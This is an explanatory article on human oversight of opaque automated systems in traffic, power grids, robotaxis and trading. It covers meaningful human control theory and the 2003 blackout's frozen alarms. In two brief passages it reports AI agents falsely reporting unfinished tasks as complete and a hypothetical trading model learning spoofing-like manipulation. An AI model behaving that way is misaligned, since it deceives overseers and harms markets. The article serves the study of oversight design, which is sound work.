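# Human oversight of opaque automated systems in infrastructure and financial markets

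## Which systems are overseen, and by whom

Human oversight of an automated system means that people, called overseers, supervise it while it runs and can correct, override or stop it. Engineers oversaw automatic governors in power stations long before anyone wrote software for the job. But the programs that now time traffic signals, drive taxis, advise electricity grid operators and trade securities are often opaque. Their overseers can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot readily tell why one led to the other, so these programs are commonly called "black boxes".

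An overseer's options depend a good deal on the kind of decision an opaque automated system makes and how long it takes to make it.

### Four ordinary decisions

An adaptive traffic signal sets how long a light stays green. It uses data on vehicle movements from cameras, detectors in the road surface or drivers' phones to adjust the timing plan by a few seconds. In Haidian, a district of Beijing, software reconstructs each vehicle's path, measures flow and queues, and generates about 200 candidate timing plans within 50 seconds, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). When the junction is congested, the green lasts 1 to 15 seconds longer. Traffic engineers or police monitor adaptive signals from a control centre, and are usually responsible for many junctions.

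A robotaxi waiting to turn across oncoming traffic has to pick a gap. Its software uses a detailed map and data from cameras, radar and, in most designs, laser rangefinders to set the steering, braking and acceleration, which it revises many times a second. Nobody in the car is driving. Under an arrangement called remote assistance, staff in a distant office can respond to a query when the car is stuck, but they do not drive the car or decide when it turns.

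In a grid control room, the decision is slower and a person makes it. Suppose a transmission line is heading for overload. The operator has measurements of power flow and voltage from across the network, forecasts of demand, and simulations of the effects of losing one more line or generator. The software issues warnings and, in some control rooms, suggests raising one power station's output and lowering another's, rerouting the flow by switching or, as a last resort, cutting off some customers. The operator may have only minutes to act. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, makes these decisions for about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers.

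A trading algorithm buying a million shares for a pension fund decides whether to order 300 of them now, and at what price, based on current prices, other people's queued orders and the quantity still to buy. The fastest algorithms do this in millionths of a second. Traders and risk staff at the firm watch positions and losses on their screens, and exchange staff watch the market as a whole. They see the order, if they notice it at all, only after it has been sent.

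### Written rules, machine learning and agents

An automated system need not use AI, as traffic signals show. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of control. Fixed-time signals follow a preset plan whatever the traffic. Actuated signals use detectors and written rules to extend a green if another car arrives before a timer runs out, and to end it otherwise. Adaptive signals keep recalculating their timings from observed or predicted traffic. Actuated control is the most common kind on real streets, and it involves no learning. Adaptive control need not involve learning either, since engineers were running adaptive signals on hand-written formulas decades ago.

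Machine learning replaces some of the written rules with behaviour that an algorithm derives from data. In reinforcement learning, for instance, an engineer chooses to reward a program when queues shrink and penalise it when they grow, and the program gradually develops its own policy by trying out traffic signal timings in a simulator.

An AI agent goes further and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. People's Daily's *「AI交通警察」が管理する北京の道路で信号待ちが大幅減少* (2026) describes the clearest example in these four settings, a system that controls a set of junctions in Chaoyang, another Beijing district. Its five linked agents handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnosis agent scans the network around the clock, recognises 30 types of traffic condition and analyses their causes. The optimisation agent then draws up new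 signal timings, and the control agent applies them.

These distinctions affect what a past failure can prove. Several of the best-documented breakdowns in markets and infrastructure involved conventional software running written rules. They are good evidence about how soon staff noticed the problem, whether anyone had the authority to stop the system, and what people did next, but much weaker evidence about how a learned model fails.

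### Three sources of opacity

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A trading firm hides its strategy from rivals, and a supplier may keep its code from the city that buys the product. The people who built the system may understand it perfectly well. A contract or a regulator can remove this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure.

Disclosure does not help when a system is opaque because of its complexity. Specialists may have all the code and inputs and still fail to understand the whole. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT's review of its use of the technology, gives an example. Every few minutes, ERCOT's market software works out which power stations should run and at what price. Most of the odd prices that result are caused by wrong input data from various sources. ERCOT's staff have used a rule-based check to look for these anomalies, with full access to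 their own data, but some errors could still go unnoticed for more than six months.

Learned behaviour is opaque in another way, because the system may contain no human reasoning to recover. A deep neural network is a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, and reading those numbers does not explain a forecast. ERCOT calls such models "black boxes" and reports that adoption has been slow partly because they are hard to interpret. Explanation methods help somewhat. For example, a counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. Some learned models do not need these methods. An engineer can read a decision tree directly because it is a series of if-then questions.

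One system can have all three problems, and fixing one may cause another. ERCOT is building a detector that combines plain statistical tests with neural networks to catch its pricing errors sooner. The detector could well shorten the six months, but it would also give the staff a second system whose alarms they may be unable to explain.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for an overseer's position, "in the loop" and "on the loop", come from control engineering, and people use them loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without them, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If the human does nothing, the machine's decision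 goes ahead only in the second case. They therefore consider a computer that acts once a human approves different in kind from one that gives the human a limited time to veto. An older and influential scale of automation treated the two as neighbouring steps.

Boston's traffic engineers are in the loop. Google's Green Light software recommends changes to signal timing, but it has no connection to the city's signal controls, so a recommended change takes effect only if an engineer makes it. A risk manager who watches a trading algorithm and can halt it is on the loop. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of a power grid that balances load within milliseconds, which is too fast for people to take part, so they are out of the loop. Their role comes earlier, when they design the safeguards and set the limits.

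Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to individual decisions, and a single machine makes many. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs its user's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the user objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The user is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route, but can at most have adjusted the braking sensitivity beforehand.

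A person can be in the loop without overseeing the system. Suppose an operator must approve every recommendation and approves 500 out of 500 without reading them. She is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because nothing proceeds without her sign-off, however routine it becomes. Yet automatic approval would have led to the same 500 actions. Oversight also requires the ability and readiness to reject a bad recommendation, and Baum and Laux accordingly treat oversight in the legal sense as a further requirement beyond being in the loop. The approval log can't show whether an operator meets that requirement, because a careful operator who received 500 good recommendations would leave the same record.

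### Traffic signals in 2026

The best-described case of engineers approving an AI system's proposals is in Boston. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, who was the city's Chief of Streets, describes it in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. The software infers each junction's signal sequence from the anonymised movements of phones, then looks for small improvements, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. A phase is the part of the cycle in which a particular set of movements has a green light. The engineer's screen shows the inferred sequence, which is sometimes wrong at complicated junctions, and an engineer who knows the junction can catch the error. Engineers also consider factors that the software's calculation leaves out. For example, a longer cycle near a railway station may speed up cars but make a much larger number of pedestrians wait.

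Review by engineers is a real check, but the results suggest that it does not catch everything. Boston has made recommended changes at more than a quarter of its 900 signalled junctions, and delay at the modified junctions fell by 13% on average. At about a third of the locations, the city later reversed the change because it had brought no improvement or had made things worse. An engineer had approved each of these changes, and the problems emerged only when their effects were measured over the following weeks. Much of that measurement came from Google's own system, which recommends whether to keep a change or roll it back. The traffic-data company INRIX separately evaluated a batch of retimed junctions and found 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops on average, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

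Green Light is designed to have city engineers in every city review and approve each recommendation, after which the change can take as little as five minutes to make, according to Google Research's *Green Light*. The program included 18 cities on four continents, according to Boston's announcement. Vancouver joined with a pilot that began on 17 July 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, Daily Hive reported in *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

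Chinese cities have gone further in letting software act. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reports that where an AI agent works in Shanghai, average speeds have risen by 4.1% across more than 1,200 junctions, 14.3% on 15 major road sections and 12% in five central areas. A veteran officer told the agency that most of his colleagues used to spend the morning peak at bottlenecks, adjusting the lights by hand. They now spend more of that time on enforcement. In Chaoyang the five agents run 62 junctions. A round trip along the main road there passes 58 sets of signals, and in quiet hours the number of stops at red has dropped from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8. People's Daily mentions the guidance of the city's traffic authorities but no engineer who approves a plan before the control agent carries it out. Approving each plan would be hard in any case, since a person comparing the 200 candidate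 plans in Haidian as fast as the software generates them would have a quarter of a second for each.

The Chinese figures come from state media and compare conditions before and after the change, without a control group of similar junctions. The count of red lights in Chaoyang covers drivers on the main road but leaves out everyone waiting to cross it. Beijing Daily reports a 21% rise in speed at 13 Haidian junctions, but it compares the new signals with ones whose timing never changes through the day, which are easy to beat. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* likewise criticizes research on learned signals for mostly using fixed timing as the baseline when the real competitor is actuated control. Shanghai's 4.1%, averaged over more than a thousand junctions, is probably a better guide to what a city can expect than the gains at a few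 selected junctions. Boston's figures measure delay, so they are not directly comparable with the speed figures.

### Grid control rooms, taxis and trading floors

Control rooms have been far more cautious. ERCOT is unusually clear about which systems it uses and which it is only considering. As of August 2025, it was using machine learning to forecast how much charge batteries in Texas would hold and how much power the state's large flexible consumers would draw, from two hours to a week ahead. The pricing detector was still in development. Real-time advice to operators, such as a language model that reads grid measurements and recommends cutting load in an emergency, was listed only as a potential use. Operators therefore get forecasts from the learned models but take corrective action themselves.

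Opacity is only one of ERCOT's reasons for going slowly. Much of its data is incomplete or scattered. It hired its staff for their knowledge of power systems, and few are ready to build machine-learning tools. Security standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's grids, also restrict its use of cloud computing. Operators elsewhere are moving in a similar direction. In late 2022 and early 2023, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them at system operators. The group's paper, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, identifies five uses that stood out for maturity and interest. They include forecasting and inspecting equipment, as well as handling alarms and relieving congested lines, which come much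 closer to the operator's own judgement.

At the other extreme, no person approves a robotaxi's manoeuvres. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and Baidu does so in China. The cars rely heavily on learned models to perceive the road and predict what others on it will do.

Trading is harder to classify. CIGRE remarks in passing that AI has become widespread in financial markets and cites the World Economic Forum's worry about a shrinking role for human judgement. But "AI in finance" covers much more than sending orders, and many of the algorithms that do send orders still follow written rules, such as a schedule that splits a large purchase into small pieces over the day. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, has found that the AI firms do use in trading is not fully autonomous.

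## What makes human control effective

### Criticism that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that people can always step in and change what a machine does because they built it. Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cited checkers programs that improved with practice and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of it. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine. But a fast machine, he warned, may finish its task well before anyone understands how it works, which is too late for criticism to be much use.

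Wiener's example was a driver who sees a wall and brakes too late. Automation can add to the delay, because the driver may first have to take back control from the software. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites research in which this took 2 to 26 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in 2 seconds and about 360 metres in 26.

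An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work well but he cannot stand because he does not feel his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is a long time to react, but the factory gets out of control because it makes bottles faster than the owner learns that they aren't selling.

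Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. His argument applies to conventional software, but it is stronger for machine learning, because the programmer no longer chooses the system's strategy.

### From weapons to traffic

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners used it to mean that people should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. In 2015 a large group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. By that November, nine states wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The principle was popular, but engineers could learn very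 little from it about what to build.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the definition that much of the later work builds on. They argued that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop may have neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. They also argued that the idea should apply wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, and used automated driving as their first civilian example.

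Researchers have since applied the concept of meaningful human control to uses including surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews defence, driving and health care because Calvert found work on the concept most advanced there. He considered energy but left it out, so the theory is better developed for driving than for grid control rooms.

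### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see that someone outside needs help, recognise this as an excellent reason to go out, and still be unable to. A brainwashed woman responds to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

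Their tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the people and the effects. They use "respond" in a sense taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, meaning that if the relevant facts or the people's reasons were different, the system would behave differently to match. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes.

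Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Under their tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody meant any harm.

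Neither condition requires a person to be at the controls when the system acts. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink, and a designer or regulator can also exercise control in advance. For example, a city might keep control of a car that copes badly with cyclists by giving the car a separate lane. Control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because she has control of it.

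### What the person at the desk needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of designers, operators, rules and machines, so a city could confirm that it has both and still not know whether its overseer can do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and concludes that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

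- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is what they call a "pseudo-option", as is any control whose use the workplace ignores by default. A costly choice, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real option.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did.
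- **Self-control.** She can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Exhaustion can prevent this, but so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others.

Epistemic access does not have to be perfect, which is important for opaque systems. A traffic engineer may not know why a neural network chose a particular green time, but she can still see that the queue is blocking a fire station and know which signal plan would clear it.

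Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If an employer withholds any of the three, the overseer is a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn this into a design rule that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system.

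Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. They list factors that help or hinder it, and some do both. For example, requiring a written report for every override may make an overseer more careful, but it may also stop her from overriding an output she believes is wrong when she cannot explain why. An overseer's good intentions are the hardest condition to engineer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but may encourage good intentions by making the work satisfying.

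### Ten disturbances and three responses

Roughly speaking, to have enough causal power, a controller also needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another pioneer of cybernetics, called this the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose ten kinds of disturbance can upset a road junction, such as a burst water main, a football match or a broken detector, and each needs its own signal plan. If the engineer has only three plans, she can correct at most three of the disturbances, however skilled and attentive she is. Ashby's result is slightly more general. If no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ten divided by three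 is 3.33, so even the best controller is left with at least four different outcomes when she wants only one.

She could add plans, or the city could reduce the number of disturbances, for example by keeping the software away from junctions near the stadium. They could also accept a less exact goal. Setting every light to flashing red, so that drivers stop and take turns, is a tolerable response to many of the ten disturbances. A single crude control can therefore be very useful where a safe state exists.

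The information available to the engineer also limits her control. If her screen shows only "normal" or "fault", ten plans are no better than two, because she can't tell which of the ten disturbances has occurred.

### Oversight before and after the action

The frameworks of 2026 place less responsibility on the person watching in real time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers, often developers, review the system's behaviour over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who detects a risk she can't deal with can pass it to another layer. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas Sterz and colleagues had defined it by the overseer's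 situation and state of mind.

An AI agent's actions can each be acceptable to its user but together form a pattern the user would object to. Extra layers of oversight do not solve this problem, because approving each action would defeat the point of having an agent, and a later review of the totals may come too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over the week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, which the professor would not want.

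Proximal reasons bear on the action at hand, while distal reasons include plans, values and the duties of a role. A car might respond to every reason to brake or merge but still not follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Real-time monitoring is good at catching failures to respond to proximal reasons, but people have to set out the distal reasons before the system starts.

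Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. The person responsible writes a "normative agenda" that covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must return control to a human. After each run she inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. This partly answers Wiener, since it moves human judgement to stages where people have time for it. It also builds on his advice about purposes, but doesn't require anyone to get the purpose completely right at the first attempt.

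An agenda gives humans control over an agent only if something makes the agent's behaviour change when the agenda changes. Inspection can also fail if the overseer relies only on the agent's own account. Baum and colleagues cite tests of live agents in which some reported a task as complete when it was not. An overseer needs records from another source to catch such false reports.

### One engineer in two cities

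A hypothetical case shows how these conditions work together. Ana, a traffic engineer, oversees a program that resets signal timings every few seconds. Its developers trained it in a simulator to reduce vehicle delay, and its cameras count vehicles but not pedestrians. One Monday, builders close a footbridge beside a school, so 300 children have to cross at the junction below. The program keeps giving the main road long green lights. The crowd on the kerb grows, and some children start to cross on red.

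In City A, an alarm alerts Ana that people have been waiting for more than 90 seconds. Within two minutes, she looks at the junction, sees the children and switches to a stored school-crossing plan. In City B, Ana has the same training in traffic engineering and the same kind of desk, but she learns about the children from the evening news.

| Condition | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | More people at the kerb lead to a longer crossing time, through the alarm and Ana | The timings would be the same with no children there |
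| Tracing | Ana knows the program does not count pedestrians, and that parents may ask her to explain | The supplier knows about the gap but leaves safety to the city; the city thinks the program counts everyone |
| Causal power | Her plan stays in force until she releases it | The program replaces her plan after 30 seconds |
| Epistemic access | Push buttons at the kerb record waiting times | The screen shows average vehicle speed, which is excellent |
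| Self-control | Short shifts, with a colleague to take over | Ten hours alone, with almost nothing to do |
| Fitting intentions | Her manager checks waiting times for people on foot as well as in cars | Her bonus depends on vehicle delay |
| Requisite variety | Twelve stored plans for the disturbances the city expects | Only "on" and "off" |
| Agenda set in advance | The council has decided that pedestrians come first near schools at opening time | The contract mentions only traffic flow |

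In both cities, the program itself tracks only vehicles. City A meets the tracking condition because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to the whole system, including the operators and their interfaces, and in City A the whole system responds to the children. Ana never learns why the program chose its green times, and she does not review its decisions one by one.

Fixing one fault in City B would not be enough. If Ana's screen showed the waiting times but her override was still useless, she could only watch the crowd grow. If the override worked but the screen stayed the same, she would be like Wiener's patient with ataxia, able to act but with no reason to think she should. Even with both fixed, she might wait another ten minutes because of the bonus. Both cities could still truthfully say that a qualified engineer supervises the program.

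### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons, and road users disagree about which reasons are relevant. The drivers at Ana's junction want a long green light, and the children want to cross. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave the choice open. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, and they accept that people with different values can disagree about whether a system meets it.

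They give a partial answer for automated driving. The car should always follow the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of either. For traffic signals, this means the council ranks the road users and the program follows that ranking. A council that cares little about pedestrians could then have full control of signals that treat them very unfairly. That seems the right result, since residents at least know who is responsible and can vote them out.

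Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the theory ambiguous about whether a system should track the reasons that motivate people or the considerations that count in favour of an action, even if they motivate no one. According to Baum and colleagues, he favours the second reading but sees a problem with it. Such a reason may apply to everyone, so a system that tracks it isn't necessarily following any particular person, and tracking would then fail to show who is responsible.

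Baum and colleagues reply that a person's reasons depend on their role. Ana has a duty to protect children at a crossing because she is the city's engineer, though their safety may concern everyone. They admit that the theory therefore applies only where someone holds such a role. It clearly applies to city signals, but may not apply to a market in which many firms' algorithms react to one another, because each firm has its own risk manager and nobody has the corresponding role for the combined result.

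### Can anyone measure tracking?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, and it is also hard to measure. Calvert describes a model for automated driving that measures tracing by scoring how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Researchers also have a scale for tracking, which orders reasons from proximal to distal, but Calvert considers it still abstract.

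Tracking can at least be tested, because it is defined by how a system should respond to changes. A tester can add 300 simulated pedestrians to the junction, keep everything else the same and see whether the crossing time increases. Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the cars, should have no effect. A similar test, using a photograph of a husky in the snow, would have exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. But testers can vary only what they think of, and few would have thought of a closed footbridge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose narrowing the task by having designers define in advance the morally significant situations in which the system should operate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

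Measuring harm directly, as Gaube and colleagues propose, works well for common and visible problems. Boston's engineers needed only weeks to find the signal changes that had not helped. Direct measurement works badly for rare disasters, because well-run and badly run control rooms may both go years without one. Staged faults and drills would reveal the difference sooner.

### Oversight as a label

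*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to how people use the phrase "human in the loop". By analogy with greenwashing, it defines humanwashing as using such language to show a system in the best light without disclosing its possible drawbacks. The paper argues that a robot's control loop is a real loop, in which sensors send information in and instructions go back to motors. Most decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase conveys almost nothing about what the person does.

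Ben Green, a critic of government algorithms, argues that oversight policies create a loophole that lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm, appoint someone to oversee it and avoid accountability for the harm it does. He sees no good evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

Wilson and colleagues' strongest evidence is a review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. If that holds in control rooms, human overseers could worsen results more as the software improves.

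Oversight does not always have to meet the standard used in the review, though. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", and only synergy requires the pair to outperform both the person and the machine. An overseer who slightly worsens everyday performance could still be worth having if she prevents a rare catastrophe, and average accuracy would not reveal that benefit. But anyone who relies on this argument has to show that she could prevent one.

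Wilson and colleagues do not reject human involvement, but they want people to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports it, and to suspect humanwashing where no effect is evident. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out make those questions fairly easy to put to a city or a company. An inspector can ask an overseer to use the override and see whether it holds, or introduce a fault and time how long she takes to notice it. Baum and colleagues conclude that deployment of a high-risk agent should wait until their requirements can be met. By that standard, City B should not have switched its program on.

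## Seeing what an opaque system is doing

In City B, Ana's screen worked as designed but still left out the children at the kerb. A screen can also mislead because something between the equipment and the overseer has broken. Overseers rarely watch a system directly. They rely on a chain of sensors and programs, most of which can fail without any visible sign on the screen.

### From the power line to the screen

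The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds (Choi, Jain and colleagues, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, 2024).

Monitoring a power grid starts with sensors that report voltages, power flows and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. When a sensor sticks or a data link fails, the last reading can stay on the screen and look exactly like a new one.

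Sensors cover only some of the equipment, so many control rooms run a program called a state estimator. It fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network and calculates the voltages and flows everywhere, including places without sensors. Another program uses that estimate to simulate the loss of one more line or generator, to warn operators before anything else goes wrong. Both programs depend on the model correctly showing which lines are in service. If it includes a line that has gone out, the readings will not fit, and the estimator may produce a poor solution or none.

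Nobody can watch thousands of changing values, so an alarm program compares them with preset limits and alerts the operator when one crosses its limit. When no alerts appear, the operator can't tell from that alone whether all the values are within their limits or the program has failed.

The operator's display shows only a small part of the data the computers hold, and the crucial number may be one screen below the one the operator has open. Where software recommends an action, the display may also explain the recommendation. That explanation can accurately describe the program's calculation even when the program is using old data, and it will look as convincing as it would if the data were current.

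### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how several parts of the grid's monitoring process failed that afternoon. The software involved was conventional and used no machine learning.

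The state estimator was the first tool to fail. The Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator (MISO) coordinated reliability for a region that included FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. At about 12:15, MISO's estimator produced a poor solution because its model still showed a failed line as in service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model, got a good solution and went to lunch, forgetting to turn the trigger back on. MISO noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had gone out, which the model did not reflect, and the estimator failed again. MISO's early-warning tools were not running normally until 16:04.

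FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. New data piled up and overflowed the program's memory buffers. The utility could have had a separate alarm to detect this kind of failure, but it did not. At 14:41 the server hosting the program failed, and the software moved automatically to a backup server with the alarm program still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

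The displays then deteriorated in ways that were easy to miss. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. The paper in the control room's strip charts kept moving, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid value. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed because the failures had paged them automatically. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The computer staff did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again, and the operators didn't know the alarms had ever stopped.

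Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings (the most a line may carry for a short time), and each failed because it touched an overgrown tree. The operators saw no alarms on their own system, so they discounted phone calls suggesting that the trouble was theirs. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, one of them told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the delay at slightly more than 90 minutes.

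At 16:05:57 a fourth major line tripped, and the failure spread across the northeast within minutes. The Task Force's simulations suggest that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, but operators would not take such a drastic step on a system they believed to be healthy.

Throughout the afternoon, most of FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and a neighbouring utility. The operators could have found this data by paging through the displays on their own computers, but they had no reason to look. They also had no map board, the wall diagram of lines and power stations that many control rooms use.

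A dummy alarm every minute would have helped them, because its absence would have exposed the fault almost at once. No explanation of the alarm program's logic would have done that. The case is poor evidence about how a learned model goes wrong, but it does apply to a learned model that does the same job. If ERCOT's neural-network detector for pricing errors stops flagging errors, ERCOT's staff will need some way to tell whether the prices are fine or the detector is broken.

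### Asking for reasons or checking results

One way to oversee an opaque system is to ask for an explanation of its reasoning and judge whether the reasons are good. The other is to ignore its internal workings and check its outputs against limits, later results or a separate source of information.

Suppose a learned program advises a grid operator to relieve an overloaded line by switching connections inside a substation. Even a small test grid can offer a very large number of such changes, according to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), so the operator can't compare them all herself. An explanation of the advice might point to the load on two particular lines. She could instead check the advice without knowing why the program chose that substation, by running the proposed change through an ordinary power-flow simulation before making it and watching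 the measured flow afterwards.

*AI in Trading* (2026), a Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) paper that draws on discussions with practitioners at member firms, recommends putting more effort into monitoring the outputs of trading models and into controls outside the AI. FMSB expects attempts to explain the models' inner workings to run into practical limits as the models become more complex. A firm may be unable to work out which factors led to a price forecast, but it can compare the forecast with the price that followed and check that the same inputs reproduce the same output. Separate software can also block an order before it reaches the market if the order is too large, too far from the current price or beyond the firm's risk limit.

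This argument is persuasive for fast trading. A maximum order size works equally well on a simple formula and a neural network, and it blocks an oversized order before it goes out, which no trader reading an explanation could do. FMSB also reports that today's trading models mostly feed forecasts and other inputs into larger systems, so there is usually a place to put such a check.

Its hypothetical cases show the limits of simple checks. In one, a learning program that quotes corporate bond prices learns to trade more successfully by placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancelling them. This could amount to spoofing, a form of market manipulation. Each order might pass every size and price check, so the firm also needs a control that looks for forbidden patterns across many orders.

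In another case, a tool reads a firm's notes on its clients and recommends worse prices for one of them. If the client complains, the firm may not be able to give a reason. Monitoring could reveal that similar clients are getting different prices, but it wouldn't provide the reason the client wants. FMSB proposes testing for bias and training the staff who use the tool, which may make unfair prices rarer but wouldn't explain this client's price.

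FMSB's members would bear the cost of any rule requiring explanations, and the board currently sees no clear need for a separate regulatory framework for AI models. Its argument therefore deserves close scrutiny, and it has a real weakness.

### Outputs that look normal

A model's outputs can look fine until conditions change. Imagine two programs that forecast how many bonds the market will absorb in the next ten minutes. One has learned to rely on the number of dealers offering prices, the other on the time of day. Over 250 ordinary trading days, the two forecasts are almost identical because dealers keep regular hours. Then bad news breaks at eleven in the morning and most dealers withdraw. The first program cuts its forecast, while the second still forecasts the usual amount for that time of day.

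Anyone monitoring only accuracy would have rated the two programs equal the evening before, but an explanation could have shown the difference on any of the 250 days.

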